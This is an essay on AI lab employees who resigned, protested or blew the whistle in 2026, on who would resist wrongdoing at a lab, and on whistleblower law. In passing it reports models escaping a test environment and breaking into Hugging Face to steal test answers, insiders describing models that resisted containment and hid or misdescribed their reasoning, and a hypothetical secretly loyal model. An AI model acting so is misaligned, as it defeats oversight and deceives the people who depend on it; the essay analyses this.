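OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics hardware, resigned over it in March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) called her the company's most senior hardware executive and said she had worked there for 16 months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), OpenAI disputed her seniority, saying she handled hardware and operations within a division that someone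 else led. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Customers had also boycotted ChatGPT, so her resignation was only one of the pressures on him.

The most detailed first-hand account is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). It describes a campaign that began in January, when Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety, learned that Google sold cloud services to US immigration authorities. Federal officers had recently shot and killed two people. Turner kept a picture of one of them as a regular reminder on his phone, and says anger made him go beyond what he thought a research scientist was supposed to do. The campaign soon expanded to include Google's negotiations with the Pentagon.

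Turner guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but might care about losing a few people it couldn't replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who in 2018 had signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. When Turner criticised the Pentagon's demands in an internal discussion channel, more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he wrote to them privately. He and a few friends gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two. Several senior employees signalled that they would stand with Dean if he confronted Google's chief executive.

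Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with contract terms and an internal review body, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, never evaluated it. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and the New York Times reported that Google employees' signatures on it made some US officials more wary of relying on the company. But in April Google signed a deal allowing use for "any lawful government purpose". Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and resigned without another job.

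Turner names several prominent people who, he says, did nothing visible to stop the deal, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, AI scientists who had both endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter. He warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. Some of these people may have acted in private or thought a public statement would do harm, and Turner knew of one senior person who was working hard against the deal. Dean left Google that August to found a company, but no public evidence links his departure to the contract.

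Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. The contract states that the company's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to comply. Hassabis has argued that the world has become more dangerous and that AI companies need to work with governments. A DeepMind engineer who agrees with him would see her work as helping to defend a democracy, and so would see no wrongdoing to resist.

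Many others besides Turner objected. About 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal before Google concluded it, and the total later reached about a thousand. Some 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. René Mayrhofer, a Google director, resigned because he could not align himself with the company's direction, though he said "very good people" remained on his team, according to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind staff in the Communication Workers Union also voted by 98% to seek recognition, but only union members took part, so the figure does not measure support among other employees.

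A similar protest had worked in 2018. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. One of those who resigned told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened employees' position, and that Google closed mailing lists and an internal social network that staff had used to organise. In 2026, Google's competitors had also already accepted similar Pentagon terms, so refusing would have hurt Google more than it did in 2018.

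### Resignations and dismissals over safety

Several safety resignations in 2026 were warnings about AI in general more than accusations against an employer. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February, he said the "world is in peril" from AI and other crises but that he was proud of his work there, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

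KFGO summarised more specific complaints made at OpenAI that same month. A researcher quit after two years because she thought advertising in ChatGPT could be used to manipulate people. OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to release AI erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

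In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The break-in is undisputed, but people disagree about what it implies for more capable models. About a week later, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on the request, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

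Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers did not ask any company to slow down at that point. An Anthropic employee who signs a letter alongside her chief executive risks very little. The 1,324 signatures are therefore good evidence that many AI employees are worried, but poor evidence of how many would defy their managers.

Jacob Coxon took a larger risk that September when he resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Anthropic equity took six months to vest, so he left without any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear.

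Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He objected that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He was criticising a strategy that Anthropic defends openly. The company argues that a careful company should be at the front because less careful ones will build the technology anyway.

Two of Coxon's senior colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). The three men largely agreed about the danger, but Coxon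 left and the other two stayed. A safety researcher who thinks her work makes a disaster less likely has a reason to stay that a Theranos technician deleting data points did not.

OpenAI's firing of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October is harder to assess. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were safety staff who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The three say that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information and that it has not abandoned its safety commitments.

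Both sides could be describing some of the same conduct, because working with outside researchers usually means sharing information with them. Whether that was misconduct depends on what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three also warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, since colleagues who don't know the details may assume the firings were unjustified.

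### What employees say anonymously

In November 2026, Axios published interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Researchers have struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, and some models have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

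An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. It said it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. By these accounts, the companies and their worried employees agree about much of the problem and differ mainly on whether executives will act on it when a competitor is ahead.

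These interviews show that serious doubts are common enough for a reporter to find dozens of people willing to describe them. We can't infer what share of employees have such doubts, because Axios didn't survey staff and some of its sources work outside the two companies. Some of the people who want training to stop may also still be doing it. If so, they fit the description of complying peers better than colleagues who think the risk is acceptable do, though talking to a journalist is itself a form of objection.

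AIWI found 16 other cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Six were about OpenAI and five were about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some involved judgements of risk, such as a claim that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. Others were much closer to ordinary wrongdoing. More than 30 current and former xAI workers said that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request, and AIWI notes that in 2024 xAI filed no reports with the US clearing house for such material. AIWI didn't ask the companies to confirm or dispute any of these cases.

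Staying anonymous may be getting harder. One of AIWI's cases concerns a report that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to work out who had access to leaked information by comparing the leaked stories with internal messages and documents.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI employees like those of US federal workers. The closest substitute is a set of interviews in *Call on AI Companies*, which reports that many current and former employees didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and another felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. A count of those who refused or spoke out might miss such people.

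A published whistleblowing policy could at least spare employees from having to ask about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that in late 2025 OpenAI had published its policy and Anthropic had not, although Anthropic had described its internal channels and planned to publish more. OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026 and says it protects employees who raise concerns about safety, the law or company rules (OpenAI, 2026).

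AIWI has also invited staff at six AI companies to take an anonymous survey, designed with Coventry University, about what stops them from speaking up. The answers should help explain why staff stay silent but probably won't show how common silence is, because people with a grievance are more likely to respond and every question is optional, including which company the respondent works for.

### Who they were

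The table summarises the cases about which most is known.

| Person or group | Role and service | Money at stake | Allies and outside ties | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers of the November 2023 letter | More than 700 OpenAI staff | Equity; Microsoft offered jobs | Nearly all their colleagues | Threatened to leave | Altman returned |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, about two years | About $2 million | Later joined other former staff | Resigned, refused to sign exit agreement | OpenAI dropped the threat to equity |
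| "Right to Warn" signers | 13 current and former staff | Mostly unknown | Each other; three prominent scientists | Open letter | No clear direct effect |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics hardware, 16 months | Unknown | Unknown | Resigned publicly | Altman promised to renegotiate parts of the deal |
| Alex Turner | Research scientist, at least two years | Salary; no new job | About 250 petitioners; legal experts | Internal campaign, then resigned | Google signed the deal |
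| Google open letter signers | About 1,000 staff, some senior | Unknown | Each other | Petitioned the chief executive | Google signed the deal |
| Jacob Coxon | Training researcher, four months | Lost unvested Anthropic equity, kept OpenAI equity | Two senior colleagues | Resigned publicly | Wide publicity, no known change in policy |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | OpenAI safety staff | Unknown | Each other; some outside researchers | By their account, spoke up or worked with outsiders | Fired; OpenAI disputes their account |

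Fourteen of the people described above left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google after a dispute or with a public warning. Ten had worked at OpenAI and two each at Anthropic and Google. Nine resigned, and OpenAI fired the other five. This list is certainly incomplete. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) mentions multiple employees who publicly said they had resigned over the Pentagon deal, and the list also omits anyone who left quietly.

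**Safety and governance staff** account for nine of the fourteen, surely far more than their share of the workforce. They may see more evidence of danger, and companies often hire them because they already worry about it. A safety researcher's resignation is also more newsworthy than a salesperson's. A much wider group signed the military letters, perhaps because an engineer doesn't need special knowledge of AI risk to object to autonomous weapons.

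**Current employees** have mostly spoken in groups or anonymously. Turner, Hubinger and Marks are among those who spoke alone and openly while still employed. Hubinger and Marks expressed fears that their chief executive had also voiced, so they risked less than someone who contradicted management would. Turner did contradict management, but he left his job by choice.

The record is too mixed to show whether **seniority** helps. Leike, Mayrhofer and the fired OpenAI safety executive were clearly senior, and OpenAI disputes that Kalinowski was. Most of the others seem to have been researchers without large teams. Kennedy's theory is that promotion makes people less likely to see ethical problems. This may not apply well to Anthropic, whose founders talk constantly about danger, if Marks is right that senior employees worry more. But in Turner's experience, senior people who shared his concerns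 mostly declined to act on them.

We know the **length of service** of only a few. Coxon's four months and Kalinowski's 16 look short, but AI companies have grown so fast that many of their colleagues were new too. We couldn't tell whether newness mattered at Theranos for the same reason. We know the financial stakes in even fewer cases, and people have more reason to mention giving up a large sum than a small one.

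The clearest successes came when employees had strong leverage or a narrow demand. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave in 2023, and Kokotajlo only had to make an exit agreement's terms public. Since 2018, employees who asked a company to give up a major contract or slow its research have mostly failed. AIWI reports that all six of its named whistleblowers, including Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen, achieved some change at their companies. But it selected its cases from more than 70, and people tend to remember whistleblowers who changed something.

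## Who would be likely to resist serious wrongdoing at an AI lab?

Most known disputes at AI companies were over matters that many employees could discuss, such as contracts, release plans and the direction of the industry, but no public case shows how AI employees respond to a secret request made to a small team. We can only start from the evidence from other companies and adjust it for how AI labs differ.

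The leaders of a top AI lab might ask a few employees to give the next model a *hidden loyalty*, so that it serves customers normally but advances the leaders' personal interests when it can. Or, after a test shows that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, they might ask employees to leave the result out of the company's published safety report.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why an AI model's hidden loyalty could matter so much. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, and some attempts have failed because too many refused. If AI systems can do these people's work, the few who control the systems may need hardly anyone else. Governments and armies might adopt a secretly loyal model without knowing it, and the model could pass its loyalty on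 to later models it helps build. This scenario is hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that any lab has tried it.

Hiding the test result would be easier to recognise as wrong than building the hidden loyalty into the model. It resembles deleting data points at Theranos, and anyone who runs such tests knows what the report should contain. Leaders could describe the loyalty as an emergency override that protects the model from thieves or a hostile government. They could also split the work so that one engineer writes training examples, another runs the training, and neither learns the purpose.

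### Who on the team would object?

Seniority could make an employee more or less likely to resist, and the evidence gives little basis for saying which effect would be stronger. Kennedy and Anderson's experiment suggests that senior people are less likely to object to what their group is doing. Many AI employees also believe that the world will be safer if their own company builds advanced AI before its rivals do. A research director who believes this may accept that publishing the test result would let a less careful company take the lead. But the same director could call a board member, and Packer's model predicts that committed members will object when they think the group is harming itself. Belief in the mission should cause more resistance to the hidden loyalty than to the missing test result, because favouring a few executives is hard to reconcile with a mission to benefit everyone.

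An employee's job is probably a better guide than her rank to whether she would resist, as it was at WorldCom. Someone who tests models, like an auditor, is allowed to ask awkward questions and didn't build what she is criticising. So she is more likely than a training engineer of the same rank to object to hiding a test result. This deserves moderate confidence at most, because the many departures of safety staff from AI companies may partly reflect whom the companies hire rather than the job itself. She would also have less chance to object to a hidden loyalty in a model, because the leaders would have no reason to tell her.

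A newcomer's outside standards may be less help in recognizing wrongdoing at an AI lab than elsewhere. AI testing is so young that a recruit from a rival lab may have learned the same habits there, though someone from drug testing or aviation might be shocked by them. A newcomer would also rarely hear about a plan to do wrong, because labs restrict sensitive projects to a few people, and leaders with a secret would choose people they have known for years. She may also have a large grant of unvested equity, meaning shares she receives only if she stays long enough, so she can have more to lose than a newcomer elsewhere. The evidence that newcomers report more wrongdoing is already weak, and these differences make it weaker still for AI labs.

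It may matter more that the request is new. Nobody on the team has similar past deception to justify, unless the leaders have prepared them with smaller requests, such as leaving an embarrassing but harmless result out of an earlier report. Milgram's participants were most likely to refuse when the learner first asked to be released. The closest equivalent here might be the first instruction to mislead the company's safety staff. An engineer who follows that instruction will probably follow the next one too.

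AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, so fear of unemployment should deter fewer of them than other workers. Their shares are a bigger obstacle. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff often depend on sales that the company organises. A lab may therefore have influence even over former employees. If an engineer with three job offers and several million dollars in shares is asked to take part in wrongdoing, the response that puts the least money at risk is to resign politely and say nothing. Studies of unemployment benefits and rewards give good evidence that money affects reporting, but they mostly concern people with far less money than that. We can be fairly confident that some troubled employees would leave quietly, but much less confident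 about how many would report.

Other outside ties can make an AI employee more dependent on the industry. A foreign engineer who loses her job may also lose her right to stay in the country. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area, both spouses often work in AI. A researcher might then have to consider her husband's career as well as her own. Most of her friends might also share her employer's view of what is normal.

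The evidence is strongest for the effect of allies, at least on its direction. In Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's 2017 experiment, having two people refuse in the same room more than tripled refusals. One open objection in a team meeting could therefore stop the plan, or at least force the leaders to find another team. Leaders could prevent this by approaching people one at a time and forbidding them to discuss the project. Allies are also scarcer because some employees have already left over safety. And a close-knit team may protect its own members, as the survey of US federal employees suggests. AI employees have organised very quickly when they all knew about a contract or a dismissal, but they can't organise over something that only a few of them know about.

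Disposition is the least helpful predictor of what any one person would do. People who care more about outsiders, or who score higher on the personality trait Honesty-Humility, seem somewhat more likely to report wrongdoing. Labs may attract many people who care about humanity as a whole, but that concern wouldn't necessarily lead them to resist, since leaders could argue that humanity will be safer if the leaders stay in control.

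### Screening for people who would resist

A lab could try to staff its most sensitive teams with people likely to resist wrongdoing, but a personality test would not identify them reliably. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, 100 of whom would report a fraud, only 23 of the 100 employees with the highest Honesty-Humility scores would report it.

Leaders planning something wrong could use the same test to choose people unlikely to report it. On the same assumptions, only about three of the 100 lowest scorers would report. If each person decided independently, the chance that at least one member of a three-person team would report is about 54% for high scorers, 27% for people chosen at random and 9% for low scorers.

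In practice the leaders wouldn't need a test to find people who will keep quiet, because they already know who signed the open letters, who complained about the last launch and who has never complained about anything. This is better information than a questionnaire provides, and they need only a handful of people. A lab that wants resisters in the right places would do better not to let its leaders choose the people. For example, it could automatically send every dangerous test result to a fixed list of recipients, some of them outside the company.

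### How many people would have to know?

The number of people who know about the wrongdoing may matter as much as who they are. In the 2012 experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and van Lange, 9% of students reported the experimenter. If each informed employee independently has a 9% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report rises from 9% with one employee to about 25% with three (1 − 0.91³).

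The table compares this with two less convenient assumptions. The first is that colleagues influence each other so strongly that nobody would report in seven out of ten teams, while each member of the other three teams has a 30% chance of reporting, so the average is still 9%. The second is that the leaders choose people who each have only a 3% chance of reporting, about the same as the low scorers.

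| People who know | Independent, 9% each | Colleagues influence each other, 9% on average | Chosen by leaders, 3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 29% | 26% |
| 50 | 99% | 30% | 78% |

If fifty people know a secret and each decides independently whether to reveal it, it looks almost certain to come out. If they follow each other's lead, the chance is only 30%, hardly higher than with ten people. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and influence can also make disclosure more likely, since a first objector may encourage others. A larger group still makes disclosure more likely when leaders hand-pick its members, but leaders who can choose whom to tell will also choose to tell very few people.

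The 9% comes from students who had little to lose, so it isn't an estimate for AI labs. Employees with shares and careers at stake might report much less often. But the students had only a short time to decide about a harmful study, while an employee could think for weeks about helping someone take power in secret. The table is useful for comparing situations, but its percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

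### When AI can do the refuser's work

An engineer's refusal used to delay a project because someone else had to write her code. AI now writes most of the code at leading labs, so a colleague who is willing to carry on can often replace her in an afternoon. In the same student experiment, 77% complied. If each member of a three-person team independently had that chance of complying, a project that needed all three would have about a 46% chance of going ahead, compared with about 99% if it needed only one of them to direct the AI. A leader with enough technical skill might be able to direct the AI without any of them.

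Refusal still works where the company depends on a particular person, such as someone who controls access to the training computers, must approve the safety report, or is the only one who understands an unusual part of the system. Automation doesn't by itself remove these powers, but leaders can reassign them.

Reporting can work even if the employee is easy to replace, so it should become more important as refusal becomes less effective. But automation also reduces the number of people who have anything to report. If a project that once took fifty engineers now takes three, the figure in the table's first column falls from 99% to 25%, even if each employee is just as brave.

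AI models could take over part of the role of employees who refuse, since developers already train models to decline some harmful requests. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers instruct their models not to help with coups, and audit them for secret loyalties. A coding model might then decline to build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Leaders could get around this by using a version without that training, unless people they don't control can check which versions are in use.

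### What the law protects in late 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is in force. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still only a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no action by June 2026 except referral to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues called the proposal's best chance of a vote. In the European Union, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, began on 2 August 2026.

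An employee first needs to know whether the law covers her concern. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Any employee who reasonably believes that her company has done so can tell a government agency, and the law forbids the company from punishing her for it. A safety report that leaves out the test result showing that the model can help make a biological weapon could well count as materially misleading.

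A hidden loyalty fits SB 53 less well. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* limits catastrophic risks to cases where a model is likely enough to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this excludes crimes that a person directs the model to commit, however large. If the leaders said they were directing the model, an engineer could answer that it was escaping its users' control, but she would have to make that argument before knowing whether a court would accept it.

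She might not qualify for protection even if she won the argument. For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only *covered employees*, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester probably qualifies, but an engineer who writes training examples may not. The law also leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models.

The federal bill would remove much of this uncertainty. It would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers it to SB 53 because it covers more people and more kinds of disclosure. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn about the bill's requirement that the company has failed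 "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Leaders who had hidden the test result could say they had ordered a new test, and the employee would then have to prove that this wasn't enough.

A third proposal might also cover the hidden loyalty. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced an October bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. The commission acts against businesses that deceive consumers, and selling an assistant that secretly works for someone else looks like deception.

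An employee also has to know whom to tell. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* reports that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with those accused of wrongdoing in the disclosure. That exception could be valuable when the company's leaders are responsible for the wrongdoing. If only three people know a secret, anonymity offers much less protection, because one of them must have reported it.

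The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes an inbox outside the company where people professionally connected to an AI provider can send documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco could probably use it if her company sells its model in Europe, but EU law may do little to protect her job in California. AIWI advises insiders to talk to a lawyer before making contact, and says that Americans may qualify for protection through the US securities regulator. Even inside the EU, some member states may be slow to apply the new whistleblower protection, according to the explainer site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

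Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to a newspaper, as Cheung and Haugen both did. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be pointless, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

California's SB 53 reduces the risk of losing a job, and the federal bill would too. Under SB 53, an employee can sue, and once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted anyway. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The federal bill would give an employee who wins her case her job back with double back pay. It doesn't expressly protect someone who refuses an unlawful order without reporting it, so an engineer who only refuses would be less protected than one who calls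 a regulator.

For many AI staff, their shares matter more than their salary. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the federal bill would stop a company from taking back equity, and they want Congress to add a sentence prohibiting it. The bill also doesn't address immigration status, so concern about that status would still give a foreign engineer a reason to keep quiet.

Confidentiality agreements are another barrier. SB 53 forbids developers from even making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting these dangers (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The federal bill would make such agreements unenforceable against someone who has already reported. Sayidali and colleagues think that comes too late. They cite a government study which found that sweeping agreements deter people even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

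Outside testers often see the same results as employees and have less reason to be loyal to the lab, but they are among the least protected. A lab can cut off their access to a model, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers researchers the lab doesn't pay. The EU rules are broader and cover contractors and suppliers.

Employees may also expect a report to achieve nothing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and that the state office that receives companies' incident reports has no clear power to make them change what they are doing. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since August, the office can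 also enforce the AI Act's rules, including those on biological risks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

SB 53 may not last in its present form. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. Whistleblower groups had already argued, in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), that overriding state laws this way would remove critical protections for AI staff. If Congress did that without passing the federal whistleblower bill or something similar, the engineer with the hidden test result would lose her clearest legal protection.
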